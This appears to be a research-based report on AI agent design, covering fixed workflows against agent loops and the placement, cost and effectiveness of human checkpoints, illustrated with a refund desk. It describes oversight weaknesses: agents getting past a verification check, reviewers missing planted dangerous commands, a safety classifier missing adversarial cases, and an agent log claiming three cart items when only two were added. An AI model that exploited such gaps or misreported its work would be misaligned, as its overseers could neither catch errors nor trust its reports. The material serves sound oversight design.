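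Kumar and colleagues then had models write the workflows, with Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly examining failures and rewriting the steps. On eight tasks, the best version averaged 76%, compared with 55% for workflows written by people. Part of this lead comes from selection, because the score is the best of several rounds on the same evaluation questions. Some of the winning programs solved the problem in ordinary code without calling a language model. One of these raised accuracy on trip planning from 21% to 100%. The results suggest that fixed steps don't have to come from a developer, since a general model can work out a procedure once and ordinary software can then repeat it with little compute.

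Lim and colleagues ran the comparison closest to a refund desk, using the simulated bank from τ-Knowledge. They tested five models as free agents, as free agents with written procedures, and inside a state machine. The state machine is code that moves the conversation through set phases and limits the tools available in each. It lowered task success for four of the five models.

One reason may be that few of the failures concerned order. Lim and colleagues cite the benchmark's analysis, which attributed about 5% of failures to steps in the wrong order and about 4% to trusting a customer's claim without checking it. Poor searches and unwarranted assumptions caused about 23%. A fixed sequence does little to prevent those failures, and it can get in the way when a conversation changes direction. In the simulated bank, for example, a customer may mention finding a missing debit card only after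 the agent has frozen it and two others.

The state machine was also supposed to stop agents from changing an account before they had verified the customer. It allowed changes only in a later phase, but the software sometimes misidentified the conversation's phase, and agents got past the check. Lim and colleagues then attached the same requirement to the tools that make changes. None of the 467 changes that followed was unauthorised, and task success did not fall.

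Written procedures made no difference to task success on average, but they helped when the agent had to search for documents and hurt slightly when it already had the right ones. When only one of the two agents succeeded at a task, it was the one with procedures 42% of the time if the right documents were supplied and 63% of the time with ordinary search. Nearly all organizations have imperfect search tools, so they should probably write their procedures down. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) also found that specific instructions beat vague ones on most of 12 financial tasks at similar cost.

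Dividing work into steps creates its own risk, because each step depends on the information passed on by the previous one. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested workflows in which one stage reviews a case and hands it to another that acts. In 16% to 70% of handoffs, depending on the model, a binding condition was no longer stated as binding. For example, "do not refund until the parcel arrives" might be summarized as "parcel expected soon" for the step that issues the refund. A developer can avoid this by storing such conditions as data that code checks, so that no model has to restate them.

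### Which tasks suit which design

The best reason to fix an agent's steps is that the sequence is already known. Tax calculations follow a procedure that somebody can write down, and the fixed workflow did much better on them. The benefit depends on how many cases the procedure covers. A shop can fix the steps for product returns if the same five steps handle 95% of them, and send the rest elsewhere. But if customers regularly combine a return with a missing parcel and a disputed charge, a developer would need to write so many branches that letting the model choose the steps will often work better.

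The loop is therefore better suited to varied tasks, provided that the model is good enough to choose its own steps. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for fixed steps on well-defined problems. The loop led by only four points on τ-bench retail, and the simulated bank test compared a free agent with just one state machine, which a better developer might have improved. *FDABench* (2025), which tested 12 models on data-analysis tasks, suggests that choosing a design based on easy cases is risky. Its planning workflow was cheap to run but did much worse on hard tasks, while a design with several cooperating agents still did well on them.

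Letting the model choose its steps is safer when the work is easy to check, because the agent can detect its errors and try again. Programming tasks usually allow this. A refund agent can check that an order exists and that the amounts add up, but it has no way to test whether it has judged a customer's excuse correctly. When checks are poor, a fixed sequence at least makes sure that the agent looks at the delivery date before it decides.

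Reversibility matters more for the final action than for the order of the steps. An agent can look up orders in any sequence without harm, and a bad search wastes only a few seconds. A payment to the wrong account may be permanent, and in the simulated bank a fixed sequence did not reliably prevent such payments. For the refund desk, the evidence supports a short fixed path for routine returns, a loop for unusual ones, and the same software check on the refund tool in both.

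## Where to put a human checkpoint and what it costs

Software cannot judge whether a hospital stay excuses a late return, so a shop that uses an agent for returns has to pay an employee to decide. Reviewing too few decisions lets expensive mistakes through, but reviewing all of them uses up much of what the shop saved by using the agent. Checkpoints are most useful for actions that are fairly likely to be wrong, expensive if they are, and clear enough for a reviewer to correct.

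### Five kinds of checkpoint

A person can step in before, during or after the agent's work, and she needs different information each time.

| Checkpoint | What the person decides | What she needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing a plan | Whether the agent has understood the task and chosen a sensible approach | The planned steps and the assumptions behind them |
| Approving an action | Whether one action may go ahead | The exact action, whom or what it affects, and the reason for it |
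| Reviewing a draft | Whether a reply or document is right | The draft, with the source of each claim |
| Taking over a case | How to finish the work | The current state of the case, what the agent has tried, and what it has told the customer |
| Auditing a sample | Whether finished work is good enough in general | Complete records and an independent way to find the right answer |

A plan is easy to correct because the agent hasn't acted on it yet, but it cannot cover what the agent has yet to discover. A supervisor might agree to "look up the order, check the date, pay the refund" before anyone knows that the parcel went to the wrong address. Taking over is harder, because the supervisor starts in the middle of a case and may contradict something the agent has promised. Hsu and colleagues see this handoff as where the risk lies with agents that ask for help. An audit comes too late to help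 most of the cases it samples, but it can show which kinds of case need an earlier checkpoint.

### What triggers a checkpoint

The simplest trigger for a human checkpoint is the type of action. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to reverse. Drafting an email is fully reversible, while moving funds is not. Judging by actions alone, they consider an agent that reads records with full autonomy less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

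Software can check the amount at stake just as easily, but a rule that sends every refund above $100 to a supervisor isn't based on how likely the refund is to be wrong. The supervisor has to review every $150 refund, even the correct ones, while wrong $90 refunds go through without review.

A trigger based on low confidence is meant to fill that gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule that combines all three triggers. The agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds what the agent may spend by itself. Even an overconfident model therefore has to wait for approval before making a payment that is irreversible or over its spending limit.

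A monitor is a separate program, often another language model, that watches the agent and raises an alarm. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitors can find important choices that an agent never showed its user, such as an assumption it made because the instructions were incomplete. The monitor must also locate the evidence so the user can check the alarm. At the refund desk, a monitor might report that the carrier's record was blank and the agent had assumed a delivery date.

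Finally, a person can step in when something looks wrong to her, even if no rule or score has flagged it. This can catch problems nobody foresaw, but only if she is following the work.

### Magentic-UI

Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype, combines most of these checkpoints. It browses the web, runs code and handles files for a user (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). It asks a question if the task is unclear, then writes a plan in plain language. The user can edit the plan, and work starts only when they accept it.

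While the agent works, the user can pause it or take control of its browser. The agent may also ask her for help, but it is instructed to try other ways first. At the end, she can check the answer against the record of the agent's actions.

An "action guard" decides which actions need approval. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls down a page without asking. Clicking a button might be irreversible, since it can open a menu or place an order, so a language model judges whether to ask. This avoids many unnecessary requests for approval, but if the model misjudges a button, the agent could place an order without approval. A shop should therefore label its refund tool "always", so that every refund needs approval.

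Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, with another language model playing the user. The agent completed 30.3% of tasks alone and 51.9% when the simulated user had a written plan for solving each one. It asked for help in only 10% of tasks, but that figure understates the user's contribution, because the user also commented on plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. When the simulated user was a stronger model without the written plans, the agent completed 42.6%. These results suggest that a little well-informed help can greatly increase the number of tasks an agent completes, but a human supervisor does not usually have the solution.

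They also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. Several wanted to approve payments, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a change of plan they had just requested. Four wanted a third option besides approving or rejecting an action. At the refund desk, that could be approving the refund but changing the amount.

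### HERA

HERA, an agent that measures quantum devices, shows how a person can grant and withdraw autonomy. A cryostat cools the devices to within about a degree of absolute zero, and one set of measurements can take more than half a day. *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) describes two modes. In the supervised mode, E0, the agent writes the code for each measurement and the operator runs it, while in the autonomous mode, E1, the agent also runs it.

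To start E1, the operator runs the safety code and types an agreed phrase. The agent then checks the equipment against a list of conditions, such as the magnet being at zero field. If any item fails, E1 does not start. The written brief bans some operations and requires the operator's consent for others. Before the hardware moves, software also rejects any setting outside the device's safety limits.

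If the agent has a safety concern, it stops, messages the operator and returns to E0 until he grants autonomy again. This happened once in the main trial, when a leakage current rose unusually fast although the voltage was within its limits. The agent waited 11.4 hours for the operator to reply that the leakage was acceptable. Two similar sessions on another device took 13 and 14 hours of active work, so waiting for one answer can nearly double the length of a job.

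A safety trigger does not catch a wrong conclusion. In one session, HERA searched a device for superconductivity and reported none, although it had not covered the whole range it could safely reach. After one message from the operator pointing this out, it searched further and found the superconductor. However, the laboratory already knew that the device superconducted, and a reviewer rarely knows the right answer in advance.

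After the measurements, HERA's review agent proposes changes to the knowledge base, and the operator accepts or rejects each one, because a mistake there would affect every later session. An expert also audited 151 of the agent's claims, which took 8 to 12 hours, or three to five minutes per claim. He then rated how much supervision the agent should have next time, from reading only its draft to watching it whenever it uses the equipment. A shop could likewise audit its refund agent to decide which approvals to drop or add.

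### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an action has a probability *p* of being wrong, and a mistake would cost *L*. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. A review costs *r* and corrects a mistake with probability *c*, so the expected cost with a review is *r* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L*. Reviewing is therefore worthwhile when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*.

For example, suppose a $90 refund has a 5% chance of being wrong, the shop would lose the full $90, and the supervisor corrects 60% of mistakes. A review then saves $2.70 on average (0.05 × 0.6 × $90). *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates the cost of review as the reviewer's time multiplied by her hourly rate. Three minutes of a supervisor's time at $40 an hour costs $2, so this review is worth doing. Reviewing a $30 refund with the same chance of error would save only 90 cents. If customers or equipment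 have to wait, as they did with HERA, the shop should add the cost of the delay to *r*.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a simpler rule, which assumes that escalation always prevents the error. The agent escalates when its chance of being right is below 1 − *r*/*L*, which is 97.8% for the $90 refund. If the supervisor corrects 60% of mistakes, the threshold falls to 96.3% because each review prevents fewer errors on average, so a shop that assumes its reviewers are perfect will pay for too many reviews.

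Reviewers can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) accounts for this in a system where a junior model can hand a task to a senior one. Once the junior model has finished, escalation is worthwhile if (*q* − *b*)*L* exceeds its cost, where *b* is the probability that the junior is right and *q* is the probability that the senior would be. The same calculation applies to a human reviewer. If the refund agent is right on 95% of cases of a certain type and the supervisor on 93%, handing her those cases makes the results worse, however much money is involved.

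In a long task, a late check can also mean redoing a lot of work. Suppose a job has ten one-minute steps and the agent goes wrong at the third. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo eight steps, but a check after the fifth would leave only three to redo. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks to minimise the total expected time. In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them. An irreversible action still needs a check beforehand, even if that makes the task slower.

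### Why confidence needs calibration

The rule needs a realistic estimate of *p*, and a model's reported confidence may not provide one. A model is calibrated if its reported confidence closely matches how often it is right. Suppose the agent reports 98% confidence in each of a group of $90 refunds but gets only 90% of them right. At the 96.3% threshold, none of these refunds would go to the supervisor, although all of them should.

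DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records such as loan applications and hotel bookings. Each model predicted the outcome, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated, not from scores the models stated. Models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and test condition. Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but in individual conditions the estimate was as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

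The models also had very different thresholds for escalating. When told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, some escalated half their cases at an accuracy of about 54%, while others still escalated more than half at over 90%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as an escalation raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised the share to 78.8%.

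After being trained to calculate the expected cost, the model made the correct choice almost 100% of the time when the prompt included the probability of being right. Without that probability, it made up accuracy figures and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. An organization can use ordinary code for the arithmetic, but it still has to find a reliable probability.

To calibrate the model's scores, the shop can collect past cases with known outcomes, group them by score, and count how often the model was right in each group. If the model was right on 90% of the refunds it scored at 98%, the software should treat that score as 90%. This takes many cases when errors are rare, since 100 refunds with a 3% error rate contain only about three errors.

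Selective prediction uses such scores to decide which cases the system handles itself, much as Joren and colleagues used a threshold to withhold doubtful answers. The developer tries different thresholds on cases that were not used to build the system and calculates the cost of reviews and missed errors at each. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, a second model is trained to produce the scores by estimating whether the first one is right, and the researchers choose the threshold based on cost.

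To help a supervisor choose which refunds to review, an agent's confidence scores must rank risky cases above safe ones, as well as being well calibrated. An agent that is right 97% of the time and reports 97% confidence in every refund is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not show which refunds are riskier.

### An illustrative example with 1,000 actions

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a refund agent takes 1,000 actions and 30 are wrong. The supervisor can review all 1,000, or only the 200 with the highest risk scores, which include 24 of the errors.

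| Policy | Errors among reviewed actions | Share she catches | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 | 30 | 60% | 18 | 12 |
| Review the riskiest 200 | 24 | 60% | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| Review the riskiest 200, with a higher catch rate | 24 | 80% | 19.2 | 10.8 |

At $2 a review, reviewing everything costs $2,000 instead of $400. If the reviewer's catch rate stays the same, the 800 extra reviews catch 3.6 more errors, at about $444 each. They are worth doing only if an uncaught error costs more than that on average.

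The lighter load could also help her catch more errors. In the time it takes to review 1,000 actions for three minutes each, she could spend 15 minutes on each of the 200. Selective review leaves fewer errors than full review once her catch rate exceeds 75%. Whether people catch more errors when they review fewer cases is an empirical question.

The result also depends heavily on how well the risk score identifies errors. If the score were no better than chance, the 200 actions it selected would contain only about six of the 30 errors, and more than 25 would remain even if reviewers caught 80% of those six.

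In this example, six errors fall outside the 200 riskiest actions. A random audit of 50 of the other 800 actions would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. The shop should therefore keep a separate trigger for large amounts, in case one of those six is expensive.

### What a reviewer needs

Moving a checkpoint changes which errors a reviewer sees, but may not make her better at correcting them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of methods for overseeing agents that operate computers, in which the choice of method affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them. The chance of correction, *c*, also depends on what the reviewer can see and do.

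A reviewer needs to see the evidence next to the claim. Farzi and colleagues built a prototype for lawyers that shows a summary of witness testimony beside the transcript and highlights the supporting passages. In one example, the summary gives the value of a life insurance policy as $10 million. The cited passage includes the amount but does not mention life insurance, so the prototype marks the citation as insufficient. The lawyer can see the problem without searching hundreds of pages, but Farzi and colleagues do not report a test with users.

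An agent's own account of its work is not independent evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who ordered a pizza with side dishes through Magentic-UI. The user believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The researchers later designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

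The reviewer should also see an action's consequences before approving it. "Approve refund?" is much less useful than "Pay $90 to the gift card used for order 417; the warehouse has not received the parcel". Similarly, Hsu and colleagues require that when an agent needs approval for every important action, the reviewer must see the specific resource the action will affect.

Reviewers need enough time to use this information. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. An organization that expects a reviewer to handle 60 approvals an hour allows one minute for each, even if its policy calls for careful review.

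The reviewer's refusal must also stop the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action, from an effective gate, which changes what the system can do next. The shop can test its gate by rejecting a trial refund and checking that no money moves. The supervisor also needs to know that her manager will not overrule her for slowing things down.

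Being able to undo an action reduces the loss, *L*, so fewer reviews are worth doing. If the shop holds each refund for a day before sending the money, the supervisor can cancel a mistake she notices that afternoon. HERA's laboratory keeps every version of its knowledge base, so it can restore an earlier one if an approved change turns out to be wrong.

The planted errors that Armstrong and Shah recommend would also let the shop estimate *c*, as long as software stops any wrong refund the supervisor approves. Hsu and colleagues suggest this kind of test, as well as recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If the records show that reviewers approve almost everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as one that handles the whole task itself and only asks for help, even if its settings require a person to approve every important action.

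## Do human checkpoints catch the errors?

The refund calculations are based on the assumption that a supervisor corrects 60% of mistakes. Anthropic measured a similar kind of review in 2026 and found that people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous actions. The evidence is more encouraging where an agent hands over a problem it cannot solve, or where a person must approve everything before it reaches the customer or patient.

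### Taobao's supervised agent

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent on Taobao, its Chinese shopping site, with customer service workers supervising it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. Alibaba randomly assigned the agent to 302 of 647 workers for 17 days, while the other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which only 5.8% were standard enough for the agent to handle.

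The agent talked to the customer directly in these eligible chats, more than half of which concerned payments. A worker could watch on a separate screen and take over at any time. Two monitoring programs could also transfer the chat to her, one when the customer seemed frustrated and the other when a request went beyond what the agent could do. She handled all her other customers herself.

The researchers report that eligible chats became 16.8% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who returned with the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers grouped the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and significant. The agent may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved.

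Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by how a person became involved and compared each with a similar chat that a worker had handled alone, to see where human help worked. They label the changes in duration as percentages, but the figures are coefficients from a model of the logarithm of duration, which differ noticeably from percentages when the change is large. The table shows both the coefficients and the percentages.

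| Who took over, and why | Chats | Duration, as reported | Duration, converted | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, after software detected a technical problem | 4,879 | +19.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker, after software detected frustration | 954 | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker, on her own initiative | 1,362 | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
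| Nobody | 3,874 | −64.6% | −48% | No clear change | −0.858 |

Technical handovers worked as checkpoints should. The agent's failed attempt took extra time, but customers ended up about as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout. When the software handed over because a customer was frustrated, the worker usually could not restore the customer's satisfaction.

Ratings fell most in these emotional takeovers, but chats that the agent finished alone were four times as common, and their ratings fell nearly as much. When each group is weighted by its number of chats, the agent's solo chats account for about two-thirds of the overall drop and emotional takeovers for less than a fifth. No trigger had caught the dissatisfaction in the solo chats. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the agent communicated, since they did not come back more often.

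### Late takeovers and low effort

Emotional takeovers tended to come late in the chat, after several useless exchanges. Technical takeovers and those that workers started themselves came much earlier, when customers were less annoyed. At the refund desk, a supervisor who joins after the agent has asked for the order number three times has to deal with both the refund and the customer's anger.

Workers also seem to have tried less hard after emotional takeovers, sending 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after technical ones. A language model rated workers as proactive in 44% of transcripts from emotional takeovers and 57.5% from technical ones, but found no real difference in empathy. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, attributes this to learned helplessness, saying that workers put in less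 effort because they know how hard it is to win back an angry customer.

That explanation is plausible, but the differences in effort are modest, and a worker who joins late may have less left to say. Pay might also matter. Alibaba paid a quality bonus on ordinary chats but paid for eligible chats by volume, so workers had little financial reason to rescue a bad one. Pay cannot explain why effort differed between the two kinds of takeover, since both paid the same. Lu suggests giving these workers more training, incentives and recognition.

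The comparison between kinds of takeover is also weaker evidence than the overall result, because Alibaba randomised which workers had the agent but not which customers became angry. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics, including the type of problem, the worker's record and the tone of the customer's first message. But some customers who open politely would lose their temper with any representative, and the emotional group would contain a larger share of them than the matched chats. Some of the 0.928-point loss would therefore appear even if the agent had done no harm.

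The argument about timing has the same problem, because workers chose which chats to take over early and may have picked those they thought they could save. A better test would randomly vary how soon the software alerts a worker. Early takeover is a sensible design choice, but the evidence for it will be only suggestive until someone runs such a test.

The clearest benefit of Taobao's agent was in chats it did not handle. Workers who had the agent received ratings 0.091 points higher on their other chats, which also became 1.8% shorter. Wang and colleagues attribute this to attention, because these workers switched away from a customer less often. That explanation seems incomplete, since the time they spent on other customers fell by only six seconds per chat, out of an average of more than 200. The chats the agent did not handle made up 94% of the total, so the small gain offset the loss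 in eligible chats, and ratings across all chats did not change significantly.

### The same company's drafting trial

Earlier that year, Alibaba had tested a system in which a person approved the AI's words before the customer saw them. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 workers with less than a year's experience, who handled about 2.56 million chats over four weeks. At the start of a chat, the assistant drafted a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution, which the worker could send, edit or ignore.

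Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1% and raised ratings by 0.042 points. Repeat contacts did not change, perhaps because the assistant gave workers no new powers to solve problems. The gains were small partly because workers used a draft in only 21.5% of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using drafts in every chat would have raised ratings by 0.184 points among the workers who took them up.

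Ratings rose when AI drafted messages and people sent them, but fell when AI talked to customers under supervision. This fits the idea that a checkpoint works better before the customer reads anything. However, the trials also differed in the workers, the types of chat and the AI system, so the timing of the checkpoint is only one possible reason for the difference.

The drafting trial is also not strong evidence that people read drafts carefully. Workers sent drafts unchanged about three times as often as they edited them. This could be because many drafts needed no changes, or because workers sent them without reading them.

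The assistant raised ratings by 0.812 points for the fifth of workers with the lowest earlier ratings, but lowered them by 0.283 for the top fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often. These effects are hard to reconcile with an overall gain of only 0.042, so their direction is more trustworthy than their exact size. The top workers used the drafts least, so blind trust is unlikely to have caused their decline. Ni and colleagues think the drafts disrupted the top workers' routine, because those workers spent longer away from each customer and answered more slowly. A business that assigns its best employee to review an agent's drafts might therefore make that employee's work worse.

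### Approval requests in coding agents

Coding agents ask for approval much more often than a refund agent would. Such an agent can ask the user to accept or reject a command before running it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

A high approval rate can be reasonable, because if 99% of commands are safe, a reviewer who never makes a mistake will approve 99% of them. Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes is better evidence, and suggests that they give more thought to plans than to commands. The comparison is still imperfect, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants something else.

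Many users no longer review some commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's earlier study found that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. Those interruptions show that users are watching, but not that they notice the dangerous commands.

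Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands when asked to approve them. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and did not tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a program that checks whether a command is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

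The people stopped only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%. Anthropic has since made the classifier, rather than individual approvals, the default for most subscribers. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests pile up. Part of the decline could also arise because testers who click quickly without reading get through more requests.

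At a 13.6% catch rate, human review of a $90 refund with a 5% chance of error would save 61 cents on average, but it costs $2. A refund supervisor would probably catch a larger share of errors, because the testers had less to lose from a mistake in code that wasn't their own and had a task to finish besides checking. But the rate is low enough that a shop should measure its supervisor's catch rate before relying on her.

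The classifier's result also calls for some caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code, which is more useful when it can run for hours without interruption. The company does not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the same test, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In a separate trial, the AI safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier on synthetic cases designed to make it fail. The classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

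Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users picked their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, so the experiment with planted commands is better evidence.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect reviewers even when they are not tired. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the analyst Fern Halper adds that reviewers may lose the knowledge they need to check the machine's work. If an agent handles all the simple calls at a call centre, junior staff get no practice before the difficult ones arrive. This is an expert's concern, not a measured effect. A refund desk could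 still guard against it by having the supervisor handle some ordinary returns from start to finish.

### A doctor who approves before the patient hears

Google's guardrailed AMIE puts the human checkpoint before any medical advice. The system, described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), interviews patients by text but may not offer them a diagnosis or treatment. It collects a patient's history, asks questions that help distinguish between possible diagnoses, and then summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct it. A second model checks every reply and removes any personal medical advice.

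The system then writes a standard medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor reads both alongside the full transcript, at a time that suits her. She can edit both, then approve the message or ask to see the patient. The researchers designed the screen she uses with ten doctors.

In a test of 60 simulated cases, AMIE interviewed actors playing patients. One group of doctors with less than five years of independent practice, and another of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, did the same interviews under the same restrictions. Doctors with at least five years' experience oversaw AMIE and both groups. AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group, and the final decisions after a doctor's review were also better.

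This is good evidence that the arrangement can work in simulation, but it does not show how much the human check contributed, because a better final decision may come from a better draft rather than better correction. The comparison was also unfair to the clinicians, who do not normally have to avoid all advice while taking a history. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what the clinicians can do.

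*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (2026) later tested AMIE with real patients. Before an appointment, 100 patients described their symptoms to it while supervisors watched live and did not have to stop any conversation. With only 100 conversations, the true rate of dangerous conversations could still be as high as about 3%. The study also had no comparison group.

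A refund agent could work similarly. It would ask for the order number, the reason for the late return and any evidence of the hospital stay, then tell the customer that a supervisor will decide. The supervisor would get the case before anyone promised a refund. The customer would have to wait, but a delay matters less for a refund on headphones than for a patient with chest pain.

### Software that checks the clinician

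Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, reversed the roles by having a language model look for mistakes in its clinicians' decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where about half the clinicians had the tool. When a clinician with the tool finished a section of the patient's record, GPT-4o reviewed it in the background. A green mark meant no concern, and a yellow bell offered advice that the clinician could ignore. A red alert interrupted her until she had read it, but she still made the decision.

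Independent doctors then rated the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The published figures imply that even with the tool, roughly 29% of visits had a diagnostic error and nearly half had a treatment error.

Patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most people recover from minor illnesses anyway, so such a study can easily miss a real benefit. Some of the improvement may have been in the records rather than the care, because the raters judged what clinicians had written down and the tool prompted clinicians to write more. Most of the researchers worked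 for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, so they had an interest in the result.

Designers of any checkpoint can learn from Penda's experience. In the first version, clinicians had to ask for a review, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps, and it was awkward to take them back. Taobao's workers faced a similar problem when they joined a chat too late.

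Too many alerts also made the tool worse. Early versions gave a red alert whenever part of the patient's history was missing, which produced more alerts than clinicians could have acted on. Penda then reserved red for more serious gaps, such as missing vital signs. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians were learning to avoid the errors.

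### When adding a person makes the result worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the people were better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

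Suppose an agent decides 95 of 100 refunds correctly and a supervisor overrules ten of its decisions. If she corrects four errors but reverses six correct decisions, only 93 refunds end up right. She has caught 80% of the agent's errors and still made the overall result worse. To improve on the agent, she needs to know when it is wrong, and being good at refunds in general is not enough.

Most of those experiments tested older systems that gave a recommendation on a single decision, so they are out of date as evidence about today's agents. They found losses mainly in tasks where people made decisions, and more promising results where people created something. Alibaba's drafting trial fits the finding on creative tasks reasonably well. Anthropic's test only partly fits the finding on decisions, since the testers would have added slightly to what the classifier caught. Penda's study cannot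 settle the question because it compared clinicians with and without AI but had no group in which AI decided alone.

### Oversight that excuses a bad system

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that a weak human check can be worse than none. He reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use, for example to assess defendants or applicants for benefits. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and do not reliably correct errors or bias. Oversight can therefore give false reassurance, and officials who believe that a person will catch the mistakes may approve an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected. He adds that when the algorithm fails, the blame falls on the person overseeing it rather than on the agency that chose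 it.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can actually oversee it in the way proposed. Green also wants the public to be able to review that evidence before the agency goes ahead.

Anthropic's test strongly supports the first claim for cases where people approve a long series of mostly safe actions. The technical handovers at Taobao suggest that the claim doesn't always hold, since workers there did make up for the agent's limits. The second claim is about how institutions behave, which none of these experiments measured. It could plausibly happen at a shop, where a manager who worries about the refund agent's errors might launch it anyway because "a supervisor approves every refund", without asking how many errors the supervisor catches.

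A shop needs this kind of proof if it judged the tool safe enough to use because a supervisor would be present. If it would use the tool anyway, a supervisor who catches a few mistakes is better than none, and it is fair to skip the proof because it is expensive.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people for credit, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A refund agent for headphones would not normally count as high-risk.

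The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

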